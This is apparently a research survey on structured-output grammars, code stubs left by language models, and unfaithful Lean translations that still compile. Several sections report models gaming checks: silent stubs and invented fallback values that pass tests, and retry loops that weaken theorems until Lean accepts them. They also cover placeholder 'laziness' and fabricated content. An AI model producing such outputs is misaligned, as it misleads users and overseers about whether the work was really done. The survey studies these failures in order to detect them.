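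Part of the gain in content scores comes from better formatting rather than better answers. On the receipt task, two models wrote prices as text ("4.98" in quotation marks) and scored zero for content until the grammar forced them to write numbers. With only 14 tasks, a single failure moves the validity figure by seven percentage points.

The remaining errors were errors of understanding. One task required a web search and then an email, but the schema accepted a list with a single call. Qwen3-0.6B wrote only the search call, with or without a grammar. Llama-3.2-1B wrote both calls, with "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." as the body of the email. It got full marks because the scoring checked only that the required parameters were present.

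Training can improve the values in JSON output as well as its form. In *STAGE*, Ahn, Son and Yu (2026) started with a collection of spreadsheets. Language models wrote a report around each table and proposed a schema and a matching JSON record, and the researchers discarded any example with a value they couldn't find in the table. They trained Qwen3-4B on about 18,500 examples and tested it on 851 others.

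| Qwen3-4B | Fits the schema | Values correct | Whole record correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no grammar | 92.1% | 69.1% | 38.4% |
| Untrained, grammar | 95.2% | 66.9% | 34.3% |
| Trained, no grammar | 98.2% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Trained, grammar | 94.1% | 88.5% | 74.5% |

The untrained rows cover only the 798 schemas that the grammar software could handle, so the comparison with the trained model is approximate. Even so, the grammar improved the untrained model's form by three points and slightly lowered its accuracy on values, while training produced much larger gains in both.

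Training the same model on three other collections of JSON examples lowered both validity and the accuracy of the values. The gains from the spreadsheet data carried over only partly to real documents. On a set of administrative and business PDFs, the outputs of the model trained on spreadsheet data fit the schema more often (84.9% against 78.0%), but fewer of its values were correct (34.5% against 39.1%).

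Ahn and colleagues give two reasons. The training reports were short, so on long invoices the model closed its list of items too early. No field in the training records was empty, so the model never learned to write null.

### The dispute over format limits

The argument over whether format requirements make models reason worse goes back to *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The paper tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA-3-8B, on school mathematics, joining the last letters of words and tracking shuffled objects. The models generally scored lower when the format was stricter. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 76% right in plain text and 49% when the prompt specified a JSON schema. But on classification tasks, such as picking a diagnosis from 49 diseases, models did about as well with strict formats as with free text and sometimes better, perhaps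 because strict formats narrow the choice of answers.

At least one of the losses had a simple cause. On the last-letter task, every response that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote in JSON mode, a setting that guarantees valid JSON, put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model had to give its answer before working it out. Tam and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini with a newer setting that enforces a full schema. Compared with free text, it scored three points lower on the mathematics and three points higher on the last-letter task.

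Critics objected that the prompts differed in more than the format. A prompt that describes a schema is longer and asks for more things, and either could lower the score. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, cites an analysis by Yuan and colleagues (2026) that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Fan also tested the objection by adding a prose prompt that asked for the same analysis as the JSON schema. On 100 competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini scored 62% with a short prompt, 54% with the long prose prompt and 34% with JSON. The longer prompt lowered the score by 8 points, and JSON lowered it by another 20.

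Claude Haiku 4.5 fell even further in the same test, from 81% with the prose prompt to 53% with JSON, mainly because nearly half of its JSON answers hit the limit of 2,048 tokens. At four times that limit, it scored 84%. The higher limit hardly helped GPT-4o mini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 89% with all three prompts, which Fan takes as a sign of spare capacity. But a later rerun of Sonnet's JSON condition scored only 60% to 63%. Fan blames changes on the provider's side, but the result leaves some doubt about how robust the model is.

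None of Fan's tests masked tokens to enforce a schema. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. They gave six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters problems in mathematics, science and logic, to be answered in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when a grammar also enforced it. Most of the loss came from the request, so methods that correct the distortion from masking could recover only the smaller loss from enforcement.

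Asking for a format lowered the scores of three newer closed models, including Haiku 4.5, little or not at all, and some scores rose. Lee and colleagues' format required only a reasoning field and an answer field, while Fan's long schema also required a restatement of the problem, the known values, an approach and a check of each step. Haiku scored 90% when Fan gave it a schema with a single reasoning field.

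One of those newer models also produced placeholders on hard problems. GPT-5.4 nano scored 89% on the mathematics problems in free text and about 30% when a grammar enforced XML. It put sentences such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" in the answer field instead of a result. The older GPT-5 nano scored 87% with the same prompt and grammar. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model mostly on JSON, since it didn't have this problem under a JSON grammar.

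The clearest evidence for schema grammars comes from Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*. They tested very small models on about 100 tasks that ask for a particular JSON object, and counted an output as correct only if the whole object matched. A grammar made from the schema raised the score of Gemma 3 270M from 28% to 57% and that of Llama 3.2 1B from 56% to 69%. Qwen2.5 0.5B gained three points.

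These results conflict less than they seem to. A grammar can fix an answer that would have failed only because of its form, so it helps most when a model writes a lot of bad JSON and the task is mainly to copy or arrange information, as with Gemma 3 270M and SmolLM2. There was little to fix for Qwen3-4B, which already fit the schema 92% of the time, and nothing for Ray's calendar model, which made no formatting errors. On mathematics and logic, the format can also leave the model less room to work through the problem.

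### Reasoning first, formatting second

Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason in *CRANE* for letting the model write freely before it answers. A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation per token. If the grammar accepts only "yes" or "no", the model has to do the whole calculation in one token. They prove that the model then can't solve some problems, such as deciding whether a route connects two points in a network of any size. (The proof relies on an assumption about complexity classes that most computer scientists believe.) If the model can write out its intermediate steps, this limit no longer applies. The result concerns inputs of unlimited size, so it doesn't show that a model must fail on a short word problem.

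One remedy extends the grammar so that the model can reason freely first, and enforces the original format only on the answer. In one example, the model had to write a formula for the cost of hiring a vehicle when some hours are free. Under the strict grammar alone, it wrote a valid formula that was wrong. Without any grammar, it reasoned first but wrote a formula that didn't parse. With the combined method, its formula was both valid and correct. The method scored up to 10 percentage points higher than the alternatives on word problems with symbolic answers and a set of logic problems.

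Lee and colleagues describe two successors. Nguyen and colleagues (2025) let the model reason until a trigger switches the grammar on. Reddy and colleagues (2026) have the model write a complete draft, then produce the constrained version with the draft in its context.

A developer who can't change the decoding software can ask for the answer in prose and then have the model convert it to the required format in a second call. Lee and colleagues compared this with a single call in 72 combinations of open model, task and format. The two-call method was significantly more accurate in 42 of them and less accurate in 2, but it uses about twice as many tokens. Letting the model think in a hidden scratchpad before writing the formatted answer helped about as often but lowered accuracy in 11 combinations.

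Sometimes a reasoning field in the schema is enough, provided it comes before the answer. In Fan's tests, GPT-4o scored 17% when the JSON had room only for an answer and 59% when it also had a field for reasoning. Requiring that field can also prevent careless answers. Lee and colleagues found that 16% of one open model's free-text answers to logic puzzles were guesses with no reasoning, and a format that required reasoning stopped this. By contrast, forcing GPT-4o mini to reply with only a function call cut its score on Fan's mathematics problems from 60% to 10%.

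Having a model answer in prose and then converting the answer to JSON in a second call doesn't supply information missing from the source. In Usman's test, GPT-5.5 nearly always admitted in prose that it had no replies to judge, and a second call could record that in JSON if the schema allows a null. Sonnet 4.6 made up descriptions of the missing replies in 98% of its prose answers, and a second call would only copy those descriptions into the right fields.

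## Functions left as stubs

A function's signature works much like a required field in a schema. It fixes the function's name, inputs and often its return type, and the model then has to put something in the body, even if only a stub.

### Loud and silent stubs

Suppose a route planner calls a helper, `road_km`, to find the distance by road between two addresses. A model could leave the helper unwritten in any of these ways:

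```python
def road_km(a, b):
    pass

def road_km(a, b):
    print("Calculating distance...")

def road_km(a, b):
    return 10.0

def road_km(a, b):
    # In a real implementation, this would query a map service
    return 10.0

def road_km(a, b):
    raise NotImplementedError("road_km")
```

All five are valid Python. The last is a *loud* stub. It stops the program the first time anything calls it, and the error message gives the name of the missing function.

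The `pass` and `print` versions are less predictable. Both return `None`, Python's value for "nothing", so the planner crashes when it tries to add the result to a running total. The crash happens in the planner rather than the helper, but a programmer can usually trace it in minutes. If the helper were meant to email customers, the planner might not use its result, and the program would run without crashing but send no emails.

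The versions that return 10.0 are *silent* stubs. If all addresses are 10 km apart, every order of visiting the same customers has the same total length, so the planner picks one arbitrarily and reports a believable distance. The comment in the fourth version warns anyone who opens the file, but it has no effect when the program runs. The first person to notice may be a van driver, and someone then has to trace the bad route back to one line in a helper. By then, other parts of the program may have stored or used the wrong distances.

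*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a silent failure that lasted months in a production system that runs language-model agents. The code for 67 of the system's internal checks was in one field of a configuration file, but the software read a different field. For each check, it therefore ran an empty piece of code, got no error and recorded a pass. The problem came to light when someone deliberately broke what a new check was supposed to protect and the check still passed. A mismatched field name caused the failure, rather than a model's stub, but the effect was the same.

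### Stubs in small models' C++

Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026), in *Décalage*, counted the stubs that four models left in C++ code. The models were Qwen2.5-Coder in two sizes, OpenCoder and DeepCoder, all with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and small enough to run on a laptop. The models wrote the code from 166 sections of eleven public requirements documents, for systems such as a password manager, a police case-management system and a web store.

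For each section, the model planned up to five functions, giving each a name, a signature and a one-line purpose. It then wrote the functions one at a time, with three to six reasoning steps before the code for each. Each model did this once with a general prompt ("Write C++ code") and once with a prompt to write secure, defensive code.

A program sorted the resulting 5,145 functions into five classes, and the researchers counted the first three as stubs.

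| Class | What the body contains | Stub? |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | No body, or no statements | Yes |
| Output or trivial only | Printing, fixed return values or bare declarations | Yes |
| Placeholder | Wording such as "in a real implementation" or "TODO" | Yes |
| Minimal | A few statements, with no branches or loops | No |
| Logic | Branches or loops, or at least three non-trivial statements | No |

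Stubs made up 27.8% of the functions under the general prompt and 28.5% under the secure one. Most of the stubs had empty bodies, and these accounted for 18.2% of all functions. OpenCoder had the highest stub rates, at 40.9% and 49.2% respectively.

Two annotators checked 100 functions by hand, 20 from each class, without seeing the program's labels. The program had flagged 60 of them as stubs, while the annotators marked 43 and 57, so some flagged functions did a little real work. But the annotators also found 4 and 8 stubs among the 40 functions the program had cleared, and cleared functions make up a much larger share of the full data. The true stub rate could therefore be somewhat above or below 28%.

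Only 1% to 22% of the code sections compiled, depending on the model and prompt. Mahmud and colleagues counted a section as usable if it compiled and contained no stubs, whether or not its functions worked. Qwen2.5-Coder 3B did best, with 13.9% of sections usable under the general prompt and 12.7% under the secure prompt, compared with 1.2% and zero for DeepCoder.

A compiler check can't be the only cause of these stubs. The models wrote them before anyone compiled the code, and nobody discarded the files that failed, so the stubs could not have accumulated through retries. Decoding was greedy, so random sampling did not produce them either. Checks used in the models' earlier training could still have contributed.

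Mahmud and colleagues attribute the stubs to the requirements. Documents written for people leave out the data structures that a program needs, and the models rarely supplied them. Their functions used types such as `Voucher` that were not defined anywhere in the file. For Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, an undeclared type or name was the first compiler error in about 70% of the sections that failed. A design step before the coding might reduce both the stubs and the undefined types, but the study did not test one.

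The secure prompt changed the reasoning much more than the code. The share of reasoning steps about validation, memory, threats or prevention rose from 7.1% to 18.1%. Among functions with both code and reasoning, the share containing a recognizable check rose from 23% to 39%, and the share with real logic rose from 51% to 58%. The stub rate barely moved, so this increase in real logic must have come from the minimal functions.

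Even under the secure prompt, half of the functions whose reasoning mentioned a check had no check that the program could recognize. In one case, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B was asked to validate a website's HTML. Its reasoning described parsing the page and scanning it for harmful content, and named libraries for doing so, but the function body contained only comments and `return true`. This silent stub approves every page, and the reasoning makes it look finished.

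Mahmud and colleagues then ran two rounds of repair. The software sent compiler errors back to the model and prompted it again for any function that was missing or had no body. For the three models other than DeepCoder, stubs and missing functions fell from 28.1% to 16.5% under the general prompt, and usable sections rose from 8.4% to 17.5%. The share of sections that compiled rose only from 16.5% to 20.5%.

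For OpenCoder under the general prompt, the number of compiling sections fell from 33 to 24, because replacing a stub with real code could break a file that had compiled. A developer who looked only at the compile rate would have concluded that the repair had made the code worse.

### The "laziness" of GPT-4 Turbo

In late 2023, users complained about similar output from a much larger model. *Has ChatGPT really gotten 'lazy'?* (Matsakis, 2023) describes a startup founder who asked ChatGPT for about 50 lines of code and got a few examples, with a suggestion that he use them as a template to finish the work himself. Two OpenAI employees attributed at least some of the complaints to a known software bug.

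On 8 December, OpenAI (2023) posted that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that the laziness "certainly isn't intentional". The news site Search Engine Roundtable also quoted a follow-up post saying that only some prompts might give worse results and that customers and employees could take a long time to notice.

*Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes a benchmark meant to measure this problem. It was built for Aider, an open-source tool that lets language models edit a programmer's files. In each of the benchmark's 89 tasks, the model must move a long function out of a class and make it stand alone. This is close to cut and paste, so it requires writing a lot of code but little problem-solving. GPT-4 Turbo sometimes wrote a comment such as "include original method body" where the code should have been. An automatic test checked for this by comparing the size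 of the new function with that of the original.

Aider had been asking models to write the block of code to be replaced, followed by the new code. It switched to unified diffs, a standard format that marks each removed line with a minus sign and each added line with a plus sign. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 20% to 61%, and the number of tasks with lazy comments fell from 12 to 4. The proposed explanation is that models are less likely to leave informal instructions in a diff because diffs usually go to a program rather than a person. Telling the model that the user had no hands or would tip $2,000 lowered the scores.

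About 71 of the 89 tasks failed with the old format, but lazy comments appeared in only 12. Most of the improvement probably came from something other than a drop in omitted code, perhaps from edits that Aider could apply more reliably.

In January 2024, OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* announced a version of GPT-4 Turbo "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'". Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* found that the new model did better than the November model with Aider's older editing format but worse with unified diffs.

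Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024) reports that the April version scored 34%, the lowest of the GPT-4 Turbo models. Yet it scored 62% on 133 ordinary programming exercises, slightly below the 63% to 66% of earlier GPT-4 models. The tendency to leave code out therefore varied separately from the ability to write it.

The April article illustrates lazy coding with a function that contains only the comment "implement method here". Python rejects a function with nothing but a comment in its body, so this stub would fail even a syntax check. It did not have to pass any check to reach the user, unlike the stubs accepted in a retry loop.

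### Stubs and shortcuts in newer models

Mahmud and colleagues' models are tiny by 2026 standards, and comparable counts for the leading models seem to be missing from the literature. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*. They took 1,377 tasks from collections of real software problems and turned the relevant functions into stubs by deleting their bodies and keeping the signatures. They then asked coding agents, which edit files and run commands over many steps, to restore the missing code. The agents ran on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5.

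Patel and colleagues kept a result only if it passed the existing tests and did not already solve a later task they had planned for the same code. A large majority of the results met both conditions. An empty function would normally fail such tests, so these agents can't have left many. However, all four models produced acceptable results on only 406 of the tasks, and a silent stub could go undetected wherever the tests covered little of the code.

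The later task was a real bug fix, new feature or reorganization of the code. Agents attempted it once on the original human code and once on the version agents had restored. In most comparisons they succeeded less often on the agent code, by up to 13.1 percentage points, even though both versions had passed the same tests. The clearest predictors of the difference were changes in how the code validated inputs and handled errors. Standard measures of size and complexity generally did not explain it.

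When agents build a whole program from a description, many failures are obvious. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) lists import errors, where one part of the program can't load another, and function signatures that don't match the tests.

GPT-4 Turbo's users had complained of too little code, but "lazy" has also come to describe agents that write too much. In *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, Orlanski tested leading agents on SlopCodeBench, a benchmark that requires an agent to repeatedly extend its own earlier solution. The agents copied and pasted code instead of reorganizing it, producing enormous functions that were hard to maintain.

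### Fallback values that hide errors

Error handling can also produce a silent stub inside a function that makes a real attempt at the job:

```python
def road_km(a, b):
    try:
        return map_service.distance(a, b)
    except Exception:
        return 10.0
```

If the map service fails, the helper returns 10.0 and the planner keeps running. But the `except` line also catches the programmer's own mistakes. If the helper calls the service's function by the wrong name, when it is really called `road_distance`, every call fails and the helper always returns 10.0, just like the stub. Without the last two lines, the mistake would have crashed the program on its first run.

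Programmers who use coding models often complain about this pattern, which plausibly comes from training that rewards code for passing tests. A crash fails the test, but an invented default might pass, especially if the test checks only that the planner returns some route. This explanation is based mostly on programmers' experience rather than experiments. Patel and colleagues' results fit it but cover all kinds of changes to validation and error handling.

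Some fallbacks are reasonable. For example, a shop could show yesterday's exchange rate when today's is unavailable, as long as it labels the rate as yesterday's. But the helper above returns a guess in the same form as a measured distance, so the planner can't distinguish the two.

Monitoring software can also fail to report errors. *When Errors Become Narratives* describes a system whose summary function counted only the checks marked "fail". A check that crashed had the status "error", so the summary left it out and reported that everything was in order.

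Some programmers instruct their coding tools to pass errors up to the caller and never to invent a default. Others add a second step, in which the model rereads its changes and replaces any invented default with a descriptive error. This can help because a model sometimes detects on rereading that it failed to follow an instruction. Both remedies come from programmers' experience, and their effect is uncertain.

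### Searching code for leftover stubs

A static check examines code without running it. Aider's size comparison is one example, but it needs an original function to compare with. Another comes from *AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system in which several agents build one program in parallel.

An agent often has to call functions another agent has not written yet. In AECP, each agent declares the functions it will provide, and the software generates a stub for each one. The other agents can then import the stubs and write code around them. Every stub raises `NotImplementedError`, so a call to an unfinished function fails at once.

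When an agent submits its part, a checker parses the code and rejects it if any declared function is missing, is still a generated stub, has the wrong parameters or returns a value of the wrong type. The checker also reports what needs fixing. In runs with Claude Opus 4.6 on the NL2Repo tasks, it rejected 16% of submissions for all these reasons combined, so the share with leftover generated stubs was probably far lower.

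The checker checks the code's structure rather than its behavior. If an agent replaced the `NotImplementedError` in `road_km` with `return "unknown"`, the checker would reject it because the function is declared to return a number, but `return 10.0` would pass. A check that rejects only obvious stubs could even encourage hidden ones, although Xue and colleagues do not report that this happened.

Searching for phrases such as "TODO" or "in a real implementation" would catch some silent stubs, but not a bare `return 10.0`. A test can catch that by running the helper on two addresses in the same street and two in different cities, and failing if the distances are equal. This works as long as the agent can't weaken the test.

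## Lean statements that compile without stating the theorem

Even a proof checker, which is much stricter than a set of tests, can pass a placeholder if the model also writes the theorem.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can check. Most users build on Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and proved results. In Lean, the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even looks like this:

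```lean
theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  sorry
```

The first line introduces two natural numbers, `a` and `b`, and the hypotheses that each is even. The second line gives the conclusion. The proof belongs after `by`, but this file has `sorry` there, a keyword that stands in for a missing proof or definition. Lean compiles the file and prints a warning.

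The compiler checks that the statement is well formed and that any proof proves it, but it has no access to the sentence the mathematician started from. For example, `theorem even_sum : True := by trivial` has the intended theorem's name and compiles without a warning, but its statement has nothing to do with even numbers.

Translating ordinary mathematics into Lean is called autoformalization, and a translation is *faithful* if it means the same as the original. In most of the experiments below, a model translates only the statement and leaves the placeholder `sorry` as the proof. The output counts as valid if the file compiles, even if the translation is unfaithful. Program verifiers such as Dafny and Verus have a similar weakness when a model writes the contract as well as the code.

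### Tightening the check in AViD

*Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) describes AViD, a program meant to judge whether the theorems in a mathematics paper are new. A language model first translates each theorem into Lean. If the translation doesn't compile, the software can send the errors back to the model and ask again, up to 5 times for a simple statement and 30 times for a hard one. In the first run, all five translations passed the check because they were empty files, which contain no errors.

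Porto then required at least one definition or theorem. The next failure was a file containing `def CongruentNumber := True`. A congruent number is a whole number that is the area of a right-angled triangle whose sides are all whole numbers or fractions. The number 6 is congruent (the sides are 3, 4 and 5), and Fermat proved that 1 is not. Under the model's definition, every number is congruent, including 1.

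Porto responded by strengthening the prompt's warning against trivial definitions. For the same paper, the model now defined the concept correctly but left out the theorem about it. The file still passed because a definition alone was enough.

The fourth failure was a `sorry` inside a supporting definition. Rejecting every file that contains the word doesn't work when the proof itself is supposed to be `sorry`, so the software has to check where the word appears. In the fifth, the paper had proved that one condition holds exactly when another does, but the Lean theorem stated only that one implies the other.

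An empty file would compile for any paper, so it is a pure placeholder. A file that states only one direction of an equivalence is a weak output. Its statement is correct and specific to one theorem, but a reader has to compare it with the paper to notice that the other direction is missing.

Porto later ran the pipeline on ten papers. Five had been withdrawn by their authors because the result was already known, and five were comparison papers from the same fields and years. Seven translations compiled, and Porto checked each by hand. All four from the withdrawn papers were faithful, and none of the three from the comparison papers were. One of those three had a `sorry` in its central definition, another was the half equivalence, and the third defined a random event as one that always happens.

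This split probably has little to do with whether a paper was withdrawn. Porto had chosen the translation model, Qwen 3.7-max, because it was the only one of four to succeed in a trial on the same five withdrawn papers. The comparison papers also tended to have longer statements with more nested cases. Porto acknowledges that the data can't separate the two explanations. Porto is also the preprint's only author and did the audit. The seven translations show that these failures happen, but are too few to show how often.

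### Searching for placeholders

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *LEAN-GAP*, provide much larger counts. They had five models try once to translate each of the 1,966 exercises in Dummit and Foote's graduate textbook *Abstract Algebra* into Lean. They also ran OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with GPT-5. It retried using Lean's error messages until the file compiled or its budget ran out.

They then searched the five single-attempt models' output for eleven suspicious patterns. These include a theorem that concludes `True`, a hypothesis replaced by `True`, a concept defined as `True`, and a `sorry` inside a definition or statement. Another is the empty existence claim, which puts no condition on the object that is supposed to exist. The search flagged between 0.6% and 4.6% of declarations (the theorems and definitions in a model's files), depending on the model.

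The models used different placeholders. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the weakest of the five, wrote 85 statements with `True` as the conclusion. Goedel-Formalizer, which was trained specifically for this kind of translation, almost never did that but made 66 empty existence claims. GPT-5 made 54 empty existence claims and was the only model to define a concept as `True`, which it did 14 times. Half of Gemma's 24 matches were definitions left as `sorry`. A check designed for one model's placeholders could therefore miss most of another's.

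A pattern search can't detect a statement about the wrong group or one with a missing hypothesis, so Lee and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.7, compare every file with its exercise, whether or not the file compiled.

| System | Exercises with something that compiled | Declarations matching a pattern | Judged vacuous | Judged unfaithful | Judged partly faithful | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
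| GPT-5 | 44.1% | 1.9% | 2.2% | 5.9% | 46.8% | 45.1% |
| Gemma4-31B | 11.9% | 0.6% | 1.3% | 15.8% | 61.6% | 21.3% |
| Goedel-Formalizer-V2-32B | 36.2% | 3.3% | 5.3% | 22.5% | 47.9% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 21.5% | 1.1% | 2.3% | 17.3% | 54.7% | 25.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 5.4% | 4.6% | 20.2% | 48.3% | 28.8% | 2.7% |
| Codex (GPT-5 with retries) | 95.5% | not reported | 4.6% | 5.8% | 38.4% | 51.2% |

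For GPT-5, partly faithful files were about twenty times as common as vacuous ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill was the exception, with a fifth of its files judged vacuous. It also returned nothing for more than half of the exercises. Lee and colleagues did not calibrate the judge against experts, and they recommend using its scores only to compare models.

The "vacuous" label covers only files that are empty as a whole. The judge could also attach specific complaints to a file. For GPT-5, it recorded a vacuous statement 137 times but gave about 40 files the overall label. An exercise with several parts can have one empty part and still be partly faithful.

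Codex produced far more files that compiled than GPT-5 did in a single attempt, but it made different mistakes. Complaints about the wrong mathematical object fell from 253 for GPT-5 to 120 for Codex, while complaints about a conclusion that was too weak rose from 189 to 338 and complaints about a missing hypothesis rose from 174 to 305. This shift would be expected from a loop that stops as soon as Lean accepts the file, since a wrong object often causes a compiler error and a missing hypothesis usually doesn't. The comparison is rough because Codex also produced files for exercises that GPT-5 had left blank.

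### The gap between compiling and being faithful

The other large count comes from Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*. They had eight systems translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, each scored its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10. This rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 54 of 59 sampled translations from a different system.

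The gap is the share of statements whose translation compiled but was not accepted. Some of those rejections are the judges' mistakes, so people reviewed all of the agent's rejections and two newer models reviewed all the others. The last column of the table divides the number of errors the reviewers confirmed by the number of translations that compiled.

| System | Compiled | Accepted | Gap (points) | Confirmed errors among compiling translations |
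|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover | 11.1% | 4.6% | 6.5 | 58% |
| Goedel-Prover | 20.7% | 6.2% | 14.5 | 68% |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 33.6% | 12.4% | 21.2 | 60% |
| Herald | 21.6% | 10.1% | 11.5 | 47% |
| StepFun-Formalizer | 20.3% | 13.8% | 6.5 | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.8% | 19.8% | 4.0 | 13% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 28.6% | 27.3% | 1.3 | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 agent with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% | 29.5 | 27% |

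A system whose output seldom compiles can't have a large gap, so the gap alone is a poor guide to how far to trust a file that compiles. Kimina-Prover's gap is only 6.5 points, but more than half of its output that compiled was wrong. The agent has the largest gap mainly because so much of its output compiled.

Each of these gaps is the share of exercises whose translation compiles but is wrong, according to the judges, for any reason from a `True` conclusion to one missing condition. A flag rate in *LEAN-GAP* is instead the share of declarations that look empty, whether or not they compile. Because the measures, systems and textbooks all differ, subtracting one figure from the other would be meaningless. But both studies suggest that, except with the weakest models, outright placeholders are a small part of the problem and weak or altered statements are most of it.

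One of the agent's errors shows why a pattern search would miss them. The textbook says that a complex function on a region has a logarithm exactly when it is never zero and it sends every loop in the region to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The agent's version of the second condition says only that, for every loop in the region, *some* shrinkable loop exists. A loop that stays at a single point always qualifies, so the condition is always true, even though it looks like serious topology.

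Another error comes from a convention in Mathlib. The exercise is to prove that a group of matrices contains the identity matrix. The agent required the set to contain the inverse of each member but did not require the members to be invertible. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition without containing the identity, so the Lean statement is false, although the textbook's is true.

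Zhang and colleagues also measured the effect of compiler feedback. With the compiler as its only tool, GPT-5.2 produced 203 translations that compiled, up from 54. The judges accepted 127, up from 45, so the number that compiled but failed the judges rose from 9 to 76. Each run ended when Lean first reported success, which made this a retry loop like the one in the stub example, and late successes were again less trustworthy. Across all the settings with feedback, the judges accepted 83% of runs that took one or two steps but only 12% of those that took 19 to 24. Part of that drop comes from long runs that never compiled.

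Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, argue that repair guided only by the compiler often succeeds by dropping or trivializing hypotheses. Their results suggest that this depends on whether the model has a written solution to work from. They had Qwen3.6-27B translate 300 competition problems into Lean, nearly all of which ask for an answer rather than a proof. When the model also saw a written solution, compiler feedback raised the share of translations that compiled from 68% to 95%, and the share that both compiled and satisfied an independent judge from 53% to 75%, so most of the extra translations were acceptable to the judge. Without the solution, the compiling share rose from 62% to 96%, but the share that also satisfied the judge rose only from 30% to 43%. More than half of that gain in compiling translations came from ones the judge rejected.

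That judge tended to reject some legitimate ways of stating a question with no known answer, so the second result probably looks worse than it should. Hirtz and colleagues then added a second model that criticized the meaning of each draft. With the solution available, the critic's approval rate rose from 75% to 94%, while the independent judge's rose only from 75% to 77%. A team that measured progress by the critic's approval would have greatly overestimated the improvement. Without the solution, the critic helped more, raising the independent judge's approval rate from 43% to 50%.

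The newest models do much better on textbook statements. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 one attempt and no tools. Their Lean statements compiled 94% and 96% of the time, and GPT-5.2, the only judge, accepted 83% from each model. Reviewers classified only 4 of the 54 rejections as translation errors and attributed the rest to mistakes by the judge or faulty statements in the textbooks.

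If a judge's error rates stay the same, a larger share of its rejections are wrong when the system it judges is stronger. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of good translations and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones. If 30% of a system's translations are bad, about four in five rejections are correct. If only 1% are bad, about one in twelve rejections is correct.

The result for the new models has some weaknesses. Opus 5.5 helped review its own rejected translations, and nobody reviewed the accepted ones. The textbooks are public, so both models may have seen them in training. None of the statements came from research mathematics.

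### Mechanical checks for vacuity

Pattern searches look for particular wordings, but Lean can test for some kinds of emptiness regardless of how a model words them. Mei and Douglas (2026) describe two such tests in *Beyond LLM Judge*.

The first tries to prove the statement with trivial methods. Lean has commands called tactics that look for a proof automatically. `rfl` proves that two things are equal by definition, and `simp` applies known simplifications. Suppose an exercise asks for all whole numbers that equal their own cube. The answer is −1, 0 and 1, but a model that doesn't know it could write:

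```lean
theorem solutions : ∃ S : Set ℤ, S = {x | x ^ 3 = x} := by
  simp
```

This means that some set equals the set of solutions, which is true of any equation. `simp` proves it immediately, so the test flags it.

The same trick can also produce an empty answer when the statement is sound. One exercise in *LEAN-GAP* asks for the order of each element of a small group, which is the smallest number of copies of the element that add up to zero. The exercise has a `sorry` in place of each answer, which the solver must fill in. A solver could define the answer for 2 as "the order of 2" instead of 6, and `rfl` would then complete the proof. Lee and colleagues wrote a script that checks whether each answer has the required form, such as a plain number.

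Trivial tactics also flag good theorems. AViD runs six tactics to filter out results that are too easy to count as new, and Porto had to disable one of them for statements about irrational numbers because that tactic has a built-in shortcut for the irrationality of √2. The outcome depends on the wording too. In one run, a tactic proved that the sum of four even numbers is even, but in earlier runs it ran far past its time limit on a more complicated version. A statement can also be badly wrong without being easy to prove. The agent's faulty logarithm theorem reduces to the claim that every function that is never zero has a logarithm. That is false for the function *g*(*z*) = *z* on the plane without zero, so no correct tactic could prove it.

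The second test looks for contradictory hypotheses. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a theorem that assumes one is true whatever it concludes:

```lean
theorem odd_claim (n : ℕ) (h1 : n < 3) (h2 : 5 < n) : Even n := by
  omega
```

No number is both below 3 and above 5, and `omega`, a tactic for simple arithmetic, derives the contradiction. The test replaces the conclusion `Even n` with `VacQ`, a made-up proposition with no known properties, and runs the same proof again. The proof still compiles, so it never depended on the conclusion.

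Mei and Douglas devised this test after a real case in their translation of a reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. One entry concerns the zeros of the Fresnel integral, a function used in optics. The function has infinitely many zeros in one quarter of the complex plane, and the source lists them by distance from the origin. The Lean version assumed a complete list in order of increasing real part. No such list exists, because some zeros have real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so whichever zero comes first, another has a smaller real part. Every language-model judge they tried accepted the statement, and its proof compiled.

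The replacement test needs a finished proof, so it can't check a statement that ends in `sorry`. It can also miss a contradiction in the hypotheses if the proof uses the conclusion along the way. And it can't detect a missing hypothesis if the others are consistent.

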